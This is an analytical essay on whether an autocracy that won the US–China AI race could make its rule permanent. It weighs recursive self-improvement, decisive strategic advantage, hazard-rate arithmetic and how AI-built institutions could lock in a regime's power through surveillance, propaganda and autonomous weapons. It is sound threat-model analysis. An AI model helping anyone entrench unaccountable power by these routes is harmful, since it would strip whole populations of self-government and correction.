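# Whether losing an AI race to an autocracy would be permanent

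## The argument that an autocratic victory could not be undone

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and many American politicians and executives call this a race their country has to win. Their case is partly economic and military, and partly about political freedom. China is an autocracy, a state where neither free elections nor independent courts can remove the rulers, and if an autocracy won, people everywhere might lose their freedom permanently. Writers on the subject nearly always mean China, because no other autocracy builds AI close to the best in the world, but their reasoning would apply to any autocracy, including one that began as a democracy.

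Critics reply that a democracy which races gives up the values it means to defend. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that an AI powerful enough to defeat foreign armies would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their fellow citizens, and so make a coup far more likely. A race would also push those people to build it fast and in secret, without public input. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, see some of the costs already. They point to President Trump's repeal of safety-reporting rules for AI companies, and to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend.)

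Defenders of racing can grant these costs and still think them worth paying. A democracy that has relaxed its safety rules or spied on its citizens can vote out the government responsible and repair the damage. People living under an autocracy that dominated the world could do nothing of the kind. Laid out in full, this reply has five premises, and each assumes that the ones before it are true:

1. An autocracy gains the lead in AI.
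2. The lead becomes decisive power, enough to impose the autocracy's will on every rival.
3. Rivals cannot restore the balance.
4. The regime does not fall from within.
5. The regime uses its power in ways that are very bad, and goes on doing so.

All five premises have to be true, so the conclusion can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If, for illustration, each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true once the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Someone who expects the loss to last forever will take even a much lower probability seriously, such as 2 percent.

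### What a lead in AI consists of

The AI in this race is mainly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can now write software, do mathematics and work through long tasks on a computer without help. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time. To train one, a company runs many specialized chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's billions of numbers a little at a time until its answers improve. "Compute" is the usual word for the chips and the time they run. Companies also need compute after training, because every answer the model gives uses some.

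In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, cites more than a decade of evidence for "scaling laws", patterns in which models become more capable as computing power increases. This is why much of the argument over the race is about chips, and why the United States restricts sales of its best chips to China.

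Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people can, and superintelligence is AI that does it far better than any person. Many researchers expect AI to get from the first to the second through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces the next, more capable AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) argues that once AI does most of the research, the pace depends on how good the AI is rather than on human skill, so the side with the better system improves faster and a small gap widens. The process has partly begun, since AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the gap would keep widening, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader down.

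American companies currently build the strongest models and control most of the world's compute. Chinese laboratories are some months behind, but they make the best models that anyone can download and run.

### Four things that "losing" can mean

In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, asks Amodei which capabilities a Chinese lead would cover, how large it would be, and how long it would last. He also asks how a small advantage on a frontier model would turn into military domination. The questions are fair, because people use "losing the race" for at least four different outcomes.

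The mildest form of losing is that a rival has better models, and such a lead can be brief. In his spring 2026 essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, cites usage data showing that the top model on the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month during 2025.

A rival can also use AI more widely in its factories, offices and government, even with second-best models. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, thinks this is quite likely. His *Foreign Affairs* article *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) describes a future in which American firms keep the most advanced services while Chinese firms spread cheaper technology around the world and build AI into machines and infrastructure.

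Military superiority is more serious, because a state that has it can expect to win a war or get its way by threatening one. But its rivals still govern themselves, and they can rearm, form alliances and wait.

World domination means that no state or alliance can resist at all. The standard term for a lead large enough to achieve this is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

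A country with worse models, slower adoption or a weaker army can recover. Only domination would permanently take freedom from everyone, and public figures often move from the milder outcomes to domination without explaining how one would lead to the other. Arbel and Tokson quote Senator Chuck Schumer's warning that a country behind on AI would fall behind "everywhere", and Vice President Vance's warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, called Chinese global domination the greatest single risk of AI.

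### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, supplied most of the missing steps in the argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought China could take the lead by building power supplies and data centers faster than the United States and by stealing American laboratories' methods. Superintelligence would give the leading country the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers. He believed a lead of one to three years would decide a war, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Inside the autocracy, robot soldiers and police who obeyed a single leader perfectly would end coups and popular revolts. "Past dictatorships were never permanent", he wrote, but superintelligence could remove nearly every threat that had ended them.

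Aschenbrenner was less sure how the rulers would behave, admitting that he did not know the Chinese leadership's intentions and that it might act responsibly abroad. He preferred democracy because nobody knows which values are right, and a system that permits experiment and competition can correct its mistakes. That ability to correct mistakes also makes damage at home look repairable.

Amodei made the argument again in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks the reader to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of 50 million people who are each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and think ten times as fast as everyone else, and then to suppose that a dictator owns it. Autocrats today are limited by how much cruelty the people who carry out their orders will agree to, and AI would remove that limit. Abroad, the dictator would consistently outwit any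 state without comparable AI. Together, these advantages could lead to a totalitarian dictatorship over the whole world.

Amodei describes four tools that such a regime might use:

- Autonomous weapons. A swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, with powerful AI to steer and coordinate them, could defeat any army and could also follow every citizen around.
- Surveillance. AI could break into computer systems, read the world's electronic messages and draw up a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never openly said so.
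- Propaganda. An AI agent that gets to know someone over years could shape all of that person's opinions. Amodei thinks the effect on many people would amount to brainwashing.
- Strategic advice. A "virtual Bismarck", after the German chancellor who outmaneuvered much of nineteenth-century Europe, could plan diplomacy, war and research, and work out how best to use the weapons, surveillance and propaganda.

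One objection he considers is that nuclear weapons might still deter an attacker with powerful AI, but he is not confident that they would. Another is that other countries might defend themselves with their own drones and cyberdefenses. He answers that only comparably powerful AI could provide such defenses, so they would depend on a balance of power in AI. Recursive self-improvement could upset that balance by letting whoever is ahead extend their lead.

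Amodei thinks that even a stable balance of power would not remove the danger. The world could divide into autocratic blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with none able to conquer the others and each almost impossible for its own people to overthrow. This possibility complicates the case for racing, because a regime might make itself permanent at home with AI somewhat worse than the best, even if a democracy stayed ahead. Amodei hopes that a coalition of democracies with a large enough lead could contain such regimes and limit their abuses, but that would be considerably harder than using the lead to prevent conquest.

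He is also more cautious than the word "permanent" suggests. Although he writes of attempts to "permanently steal" people's freedom, when he describes the mechanisms he calls an AI-equipped autocracy very difficult to overthrow and a runaway leader difficult to catch, but neither impossible. He says at the outset that he intends to convey neither certainty nor even likelihood, and he bases his case on the size of the stakes.

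Amodei's own company predicts a still milder outcome. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, sketches two futures. In the good one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies use the time to set the rules for AI. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind and China has put them to work faster than its rivals. Its military hackers are a serious threat and its cheap data centers have spread across poorer countries, but it does not dominate the world. *2028* warns that the word "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line", and expects a continuing contest for advantage. It does include the idea of a self-reinforcing lead, arguing that more compute brings better algorithms and, through them, a durable lead, but it does not describe an unbreakable autocracy over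 the whole world.

Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it stands to gain from the policies it recommends. More broadly, Graylin writes that the loudest believers in a decisive advantage are AI laboratories and their investors, who want light regulation and public money. These interests are a reason to check their premises, but not evidence against them. Amodei's recent advice fits the complaint poorly, since in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he calls for slower progress in AI capabilities while still warning against leaving the technology to authoritarian powers.

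### Which premises the doubters attack

Kahl argues that the AI race consists of separate contests in models, chips, technical standards and physical machines, and that leading in one does not bring victory in another. He thinks the most likely outcome is a lopsided balance between two AI powers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) question whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They do not see the secrecy and the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they worry that talk of a race could start one.

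Graylin disputes the next two premises, that a lead becomes decisive power and that rivals cannot restore the balance. He argues that no single threshold in AI development confers lasting superiority, because competitors copy what works. Cheap models nearly as good as the best soon follow, and the advantage passes to whoever uses them most effectively. He notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

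Sam Roggeveen discusses the same comparison in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, which quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang at length. Wang expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, so an advantage would be decisive only if it were decisive immediately. Roggeveen adds that having the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, when the countries were already fighting for survival, but that it is less clear whether coming second, or even fourth, made much difference during the Cold War.

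Graylin and Wang were writing mainly about American hopes of a lasting lead, but their reasoning weakens the fear of a lasting Chinese lead just as much, because if leads fade, an autocracy's would too. Their evidence is the weak point, because it comes from years when people did most AI research. Aschenbrenner and Amodei are talking about a time when AI does that research, and past rates of catching up may not apply then.

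Advocates and doubters of this argument agree more than they seem to about what a permanent victory would require. Under what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine", the leader secures its position by stopping every other AI program, through attack or the threat of it. Arbel and Tokson argue that the leader could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission. They call an unprovoked attack of this kind a moral abomination. A democracy might well refuse to launch one, which is one reason to fear an autocratic lead more than a democratic one. Whether an autocracy would attack depends on its rulers' aims and tolerance for risk as well as on its technology.

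Kahl, Graylin and Roggeveen say little about whether a dominant autocracy would fall from within, but Amadori and colleagues note that the winner of an AI race might not remain internally stable.

Katzke and Futerman criticize a different assumption, that a democracy can always repair the damage racing does to it. If AI can protect a dictator in Beijing from revolt, it can do the same for one in Washington. Rendall and colleagues call the fear of enduring totalitarian rule reasonable, but point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. Amodei concedes part of this. He ranks democracies second, after China, among possible abusers of AI, because the tools need so few operators that the usual safeguards against turning an army on its own citizens might fail. So the more convincing the case that AI would make autocracy permanent, the less a democracy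 can count on undoing the damage if racing puts such AI under a few people's control.

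## What "permanent" means

Someone who calls an autocratic victory permanent may mean only that it would last a very long time, as the Kim family's rule of North Korea has for more than 75 years. A stronger meaning is that the people under the regime could not end it themselves. Foreign armies, not Germans, overthrew Hitler after 12 years. The strongest meaning, which writers on AI call lock-in, is that nobody is likely to end the regime, not even foreign armies, rebellious generals or the ruler's own heirs.

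The case for racing depends on the strongest meaning of "permanent", or something close to it. A regime is not permanent just because its subjects cannot remove it, since it may still lose a war or collapse in a succession dispute.

### Two definitions of lock-in

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), used "lock-in" for a situation in which key aspects of a civilization's future "are almost impossible to change". Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most detailed study of the subject (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). It defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have a real chance. Its examples include human extinction and a moment after which every powerful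 actor holds values from a narrow range and is very unlikely to adopt any others. The paper counts this as lock-in even if it eventually ends, provided that it lasts for at least millions of years and greatly affects how good the future is.

Finnveden and colleagues reject Ord's definition because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. Anyone applying it has to decide which people or machines count and what options each has, which is hard if someone has designed the machines to dislike certain changes. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related point in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), about rulers who could change their society but never will. A dictator could free the country tomorrow by signing a decree, but that doesn't help anyone if the dictator is certain not to sign. Finnveden and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only how probable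 a change is. They use the probability that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilizations.

They concede that their definition does not separate a rash decision to fix society in one shape from the settled view of people who have thought hard and are unlikely to change their minds. MacAskill adds that the definition has no sharp boundary, since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable". Others use the word more loosely. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on how lock-in might happen, applies it to any feature of the world that stays stable for centuries or longer, and admits that this is a bit vague.

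### Three hard cases

If a tyranny ruled the world for 200 years and then collapsed, some eight generations would have lived under it, but the regime would not have been locked in, though something else might have been. MacAskill points out that it could matter in the very long run whether the United States or China became the hegemon (a state strong enough to set the terms on which all others live), even if the winner's system of government later changed dramatically. Still, a harm that ends after 200 years can be weighed against the downsides of racing, such as a greater risk of war. A harm that never ends would outweigh almost any downside, so the argument for racing is much weaker if "permanent" means two centuries.

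A regime might also grow milder without ever giving up power, a possibility Rose Hadshar considers in *Extreme power concentration* (80,000 Hours, 2025). Autocrats repress people partly to protect themselves, so rulers who were certain of staying in power would have less reason to censor or torture anyone, though they might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. Their subjects might even be rich. On Finnveden and colleagues' definition, such a regime would have locked in who rules but not how people live. This would be the catastrophe that defenders of racing fear if they object mainly to being ruled without consent, but perhaps not if they object mainly to cruelty. Hadshar thinks this future would still be unjust and would probably contain less variety and less moral debate.

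Even a short-lived regime can do permanent harm. The Khmer Rouge held Cambodia for only four years but killed about a quarter of its people. Democracies can do irreversible harm too. A democracy may be able to repair its laws and institutions, but if a race between great powers led to war, voting out the government responsible would not bring back the dead.

### What *AGI and Lock-in* claims

The idea that AI could make a regime last for ever had little detailed support until recently. Holden Karnofsky found such lock-in plausible, but called it a weak point in his argument that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "Most important century"*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes, he described his earlier treatment of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy".

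Finnveden and colleagues went much further. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and then make three claims:

1. It will be possible to preserve a detailed record of almost any set of values far into the future without losing information.
2. With enough investment, people could build institutions out of AI systems that would very probably pursue those values faithfully until something outside stopped them.
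3. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years.

These claims are about which outcomes are feasible. The paper says little about how likely those outcomes are, and allows that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goal they could not later change. It calls the first claim solid. It expresses less confidence that AI systems would adopt the intended values and keep them, because it has no argument that rules out every source of value drift, meaning gradual change in an AI system's aims. It expresses the most confidence in stability for millions of years on Earth, since a regime willing to give up growth and new technology could stop nearly everything that might change it.

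The third claim makes a large assumption, that there is a "dominant institution" which already has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of reliably loyal AI systems, and tries to keep its power for as long as possible. Such an institution could keep copies of everything it needed all over the world, so that no local disaster would destroy it. Its loyal AI systems could outnumber the whole population and watch everyone, using a small share of the economy's output. It would not depend on anyone's work, so nobody could bring it down by refusing to cooperate.

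An autocracy that had just won an AI race would not necessarily be in this position. *AGI and Lock-in* supposes that most of the world's powers have agreed to the dominance that the autocracy would have to take by force or threats. The paper therefore assumes the first two of the five premises in the argument for racing, that an autocracy gains the lead and that the lead becomes decisive power. It gives reasons to believe the next two, that rivals could not restore the balance and that the regime would not fall from within. It does not address whether a Chinese government, or any other, would use its power badly. The paper notes that an institution could make revolution impossible and still let people change the system by voting, so a democracy could lock itself in by the same methods.

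MacAskill, like Amodei, thinks a regime could entrench itself at home without dominating the world. Its rule could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of global power, which might happen if defending territory became much easier than conquering it.

### The arithmetic of survival

A regime can be far more durable than any in history and still be nowhere near permanent. The hazard rate is the chance that a regime ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. If the hazard rate is the same every year, and we call it h, the chance of lasting T years is (1 − h)ᵀ. The chance shrinks quickly over long periods, even when h is small:

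| Chance of ending each year | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 2 in a billion | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A regime with a 2 percent chance of ending each year would probably end within a lifetime. If that chance were cut to 0.1 percent, the regime would probably outlast everyone now alive, but it would still almost certainly be gone in 10,000 years.

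Historical empires fit the constant-hazard model fairly well. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) analyzed 168 of them and found that they lasted 298 years on average. Their lifetimes varied about as much as they would if every empire had the same chance of collapsing each year, about a third of a percent, regardless of its age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) instead found that the risk of ending, across hundreds of premodern states, rose steeply for about two centuries and then leveled off. The risk did not fall towards zero with age in either study. Both are imperfect guides to regimes, because an empire or a state can survive many changes of government, and none of these had AI. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need an average risk of ending of about 1 in 1.4 million a year, nearly 5,000 times lower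 than that of Ciliberti's empires.

A regime can last for ever only if its hazard keeps falling towards zero, and falls fast enough. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) gives the exact condition, which is that the hazards of all future years add up to a finite total. Suppose a regime's hazard is 1 percent a year in its first century and halves in every century after that. The total is about 2, and the chance that the regime never ends is about 13 percent. If the hazard is instead 1 divided by the regime's age in years, it is 1 percent at age 100 and 0.1 percent at age 1,000. This hazard also falls towards zero, but the total grows without limit. A regime that had reached 100 would have a 10 percent chance of reaching 1,000 and a 1 percent chance of reaching 10,000, and would be certain to end eventually.

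Ord also shows that a regime can appear to be getting more secure when nothing about it has changed. If observers do not know the hazard rate, each year the regime survives is evidence that the rate was low all along, so they lower their estimate. If a dictatorship lasted a century with the help of AI, people would have good reason to expect it to last longer, but its survival would not show that it was growing stronger.

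### How decades of safety could become centuries

A new regime could reach a tiny hazard rate in stages, so there might never be a particular moment at which lock-in happened. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant power might first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to make itself secure for a few hundred years. This would spread out the effort, give the rulers time to develop better technology, and let them put off deciding exactly what they wanted to preserve.

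MacAskill calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government can probably hold power for 10 years, use those years to secure the next 20, and then use the 20 to secure 40. If each stage has a 90 percent chance of success and is twice as long as the one before, the government has a 35 percent chance of lasting through ten stages, or 10,230 years, and about a 17 percent chance of lasting through 17 stages, or 1.3 million years. If it instead faced a 10 percent risk of losing power every decade, its chance of lasting even 10,230 years would be practically zero.

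Even this regime would eventually fall, because it runs a 10 percent risk of falling at every stage. To last forever, it would also need each stage to be safer than the last. But for anyone deciding whether to race, a one-in-six chance of more than a million years of tyranny is hardly different from the same chance of permanent tyranny.

The doubling is the weak part of the idea. The leaders have to get through the first decades with immature tools, while facing many of the dangers rulers have always faced, and nobody has seen a government secure longer and longer periods of safety in this way. MacAskill's evidence mostly shows motive. Rulers throughout history have tried to entrench themselves, and those who expected AI-driven medicine to extend their lives would have more reason to try. The case therefore depends on whether AI would give them the means.

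### How likely is stable totalitarianism?

Totalitarianism is an extreme form of autocracy in which the state demands complete obedience from everyone. A totalitarian regime that lasted for centuries or millennia would be an example of "stable totalitarianism", the subject of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. For such a regime to ruin humanity's whole future, it would have to emerge, come to dominate all or much of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely. The study puts rough numbers on the risk over the next century:

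- a 25 percent chance that AI or other technologies make entrenchment possible
- a 25 percent chance that a leader or group then tries it
- a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds, which includes gaining a decisive advantage over rivals

Multiplying these gives about 0.3 percent. 80,000 Hours stresses that all three are very uncertain, and says that the last number is low partly because the rest of the world would resist. Raising the last number to 50 percent would raise the total to about 3 percent. The most important question for the race is how likely permanence would be if an autocracy had already won, which the estimate doesn't measure. Much of the difficulty in the third step is gaining the advantage, and a regime that had won would already have it.

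The same study considers entrenchment in a single large country, where a totalitarian government could copy, buy or steal the technology after someone else invented it.

In 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate dropped to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and rose to 25 percent if only one country remained. These are one person's guesses, made long before today's AI, but the 250-fold difference between the last two comes entirely from whether other countries keep their independence.

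## Whether a lead in AI becomes decisive power

The argument for racing holds only if a Chinese lead in AI would let China take away other countries' independence. The lead would have to amount to a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination". A state that could win any war, but would lose its own largest cities in doing so, would not have such an advantage. If the leader had anything less, other nations could still resist together and might catch up, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

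*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its enemies without disturbing nuclear deterrence, perhaps with far better drones or a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's power grid, water supply and communications all at once. A "strategic monopoly" would also neutralize the enemy's nuclear weapons. A state might get one by learning to locate every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or to shoot down every missile. Against a nuclear power, only a strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's definition. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and an autocracy with subnuclear dominance might control many of these countries while the United States stayed free.

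Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for what they call a decisive military advantage. First, AI has to increase military power very suddenly, because rivals who saw a gradual increase could build their own systems or attack the leader's project before it was finished. Second, it has to stop a nuclear-armed enemy from credibly threatening to retaliate.

### From better models to deployed force

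Four steps lead from a better model to an army that nobody can resist, and each can fail:

1. The leader's models do more of its AI research, so the research goes faster. This fails if research depends mostly on something that better models do not supply, such as chips for running experiments.
2. Faster research widens the lead. This fails if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if rivals copy or steal the results.
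3. The leader's models invent weapons and industrial processes that rivals cannot match. This fails if inventing them takes slow physical experiments.
4. Factories turn the designs into weapons in large numbers, and the armed forces learn to fight with them. This fails if it takes longer than the lead lasts.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the third step to work. They describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, and suggest that a country that alone had it might overwhelm its rivals as the Conquistadors did the Aztecs. The comparison somewhat overstates the role of technology, because Cortés also had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population before it fell.

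### How much AI speeds up AI research

The first step is already happening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, counted 3.1 working days by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) for every day worked by a person in the company's research organization. In November OpenAI estimated how often the agents succeed, and EconoTimes summarized the estimates in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46 percent without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

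These numbers overstate how much faster AI itself is improving. In its September report, OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with them, because compute is limited and the tasks hardest to automate take up more and more of researchers' time. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

The few estimates of the overall effect are mostly for Anthropic. The company's staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, calculates that this plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. (METR is a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do.) Tom Davidson of Forethought reached a similar figure after reading METR's November assessment of Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he writes that extra labor from AI has already made research about twice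 as fast, and that a shortage of compute has not yet held it back. Some economists had expected the shortage to slow research sooner. Davidson now thinks runaway improvement is more likely than he did before, but still "far from inevitable", since compute could become the limit later.

The speedup may instead have come from training models to reason. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. Since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist broke this trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's models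 sped up in the same way only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from reasoning training a year after OpenAI did, and its agents contributed little.

Whichever explanation is right, the sequence is some evidence against the idea that a lead reinforces itself. OpenAI sped up and pulled ahead, then Anthropic sped up by about as much and overtook it. A Chinese laboratory might find it harder to do what Anthropic did, because Anthropic and OpenAI are in the same country. But the second step in the chain requires the leader's acceleration to leave others behind, and OpenAI's did not stop Anthropic from overtaking it.

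Another sign of faster progress comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released OpenAI's loss figures, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed them for METR. Across 13 models, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

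AI might have caused this by improving the research, but gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem, it benefited from two years of ordinary human research at once and had plenty of spare compute to apply it with. The gain from clearing a backlog like that can happen only once.

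Loss is also only a partial measure of what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Although loss has broken with its old trend, two broad indices of capability have not broken with theirs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

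AI probably speeds up AI research, perhaps by a factor of two at the leading companies, but nobody has shown that the gains compound. One study that bears on whether they could is *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, in which Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true of the largest models, AI that invents better designs will help its owner less than AI that finds or creates better data.

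Research has also found that some improvements pay off only in very large training runs, so a country could not keep discovering them without more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this need for chips to slow runaway progress only slightly, but that conclusion depends on a guess about how AI companies measure their progress.

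### What a 12-month lead is worth

The size of a lead depends on how fast the technology is moving. If capability doubles every *d* months, a rival 12 months behind is 12/*d* doublings behind, and the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d*:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's multiple of a rival 12 months behind |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 |
| 3 months | 16 |
| 1 month | 4,096 |

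This arithmetic is why people who expect recursive self-improvement worry about leads that sound trivial. Progress has sped up on one real measure, the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length used to double every seven months, and that among recent models it has doubled about every three and a half. At the old pace, a model a year ahead could complete tasks about 3 times as long, compared with about 11 times at the new pace.

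However, the factor depends heavily on what one measures. Epoch AI's index has been rising in a straight line rather than doubling, so on that scale a year's lead is 14 points whether the models are weak or strong. Neither scale is the true one. A model that can finish tasks 11 times as long is clearly better, but the factor of 11 does not measure military advantage.

A huge lead may also be brief. Suppose AI capability normally doubles once a year, but one country's AI learns to improve itself and its capability doubles every month for a year, until it runs out of easy improvements and returns to yearly doubling. A rival on the same path 12 months behind has half the leader's capability when that year begins and 1/4,096 when it ends. If the rival then has its own year of monthly doublings, it finishes with half the leader's capability, as before. The leader's advantage would be larger than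 usual for about two years, and enormous for only part of that time. To gain anything permanent, the leader would have to use that period to cripple the rival or build something the rival could not match afterwards.

### Why capability is not the same as power

An army's strength comes from physical things and from people or machines that know how to use them. Suppose a new weapon takes three years of design and analysis, which AI can do, and seven years of building prototypes, testing them and setting up production. AI that did its part 16 times as fast would cut the total from ten years to 7.2, and AI that did it 4,096 times as fast would cut it to 7.0. Almost all of the benefit comes from the first few doublings in speed, because the other seven years remain.

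AI could shorten those seven years too, by replacing some tests with simulations and by running factories full of robots. How quickly it could do this is the most important uncertainty in the whole chain. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates that soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, the world's stock of machines, buildings and equipment could double in about a year. That would be extremely fast by historical standards but slow compared with software. At that rate, a country would need four years to multiply its arms factories by 16. In a later note to the study, Forethought adds that physical production might double sooner if AI first improved itself rapidly.

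The study considers an extreme case in which a company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital tries to overtake the rest of the world, which owns about $400 trillion. If its monopoly will last another nine months, its capital has to double every month. If its capital doubles once a year, overtaking the world takes nearly nine years. A country would begin with far more than $1 trillion, but it would also need its lead to last long enough for it to build what it needs.

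Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies changed armies and think a country is unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having very large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Energy is also a limit, since arms factories and data centers both need a lot of electricity.

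Military power also depends on doctrine, the way an army organizes, trains and fights. In 1940 France had at least as many tanks as Germany but lost in six weeks, largely because the Germans concentrated theirs and coordinated them by radio. AI might work out good doctrine quickly, but soldiers and officers would still have to practice it, unless machines had replaced them.

Extra capability also has diminishing returns in some military tasks. Once an AI can find nearly every tank in satellite images, an AI 16 times as good will find only a few more. In other tasks, extra capability may be decisive if it crosses a threshold. For example, a navy that can detect nine out of ten enemy submarines still faces retaliation from the tenth, but it might not if it could detect all ten.

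Cyberattacks are the main exception to the physical limits, because software does not have to be built in a factory. A country whose AI found security flaws much faster than its rivals could fix them might be able to shut down their infrastructure within days of gaining the lead. This makes subnuclear dominance much easier to imagine than a strategic monopoly. Such an attack would also give the leader some protection, since a rival would struggle to catch up while restoring its electricity. But a country can recover from a cyberattack, and one that still has its nuclear weapons can threaten to use them if the attacks continue.

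### A rival only slightly behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise another problem, which would remain even if the leader could build weapons quickly. Supporters of racing seem to assume that AI becomes decisive at some capability level, even against a rival one level below. The philosophers think it at least as plausible that no single level is decisive. A decisive advantage might require a wide gap, with the leader at level 30, for example, and everyone else at level 15.

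If so, a rival can stay independent without the best AI, as long as its AI can find most of the same security flaws, build most of the same drones and predict most of the same attacks. Either the United States or China could then lose the race and still prevent the other from dominating the world. Amodei's belief that only comparably powerful AI could defend against powerful AI is consistent with this if "comparably" allows for being some way behind.

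Diminishing returns, copying, theft and sabotage would all make it harder for a country to gain a wide lead. Supporters of racing can reply that recursive self-improvement would produce one anyway, taking a country from level 15 to level 30 before a rival six months behind had reached 16. That depends on whether improvements keep coming faster or get harder to find, and the 2026 evidence is inconclusive.

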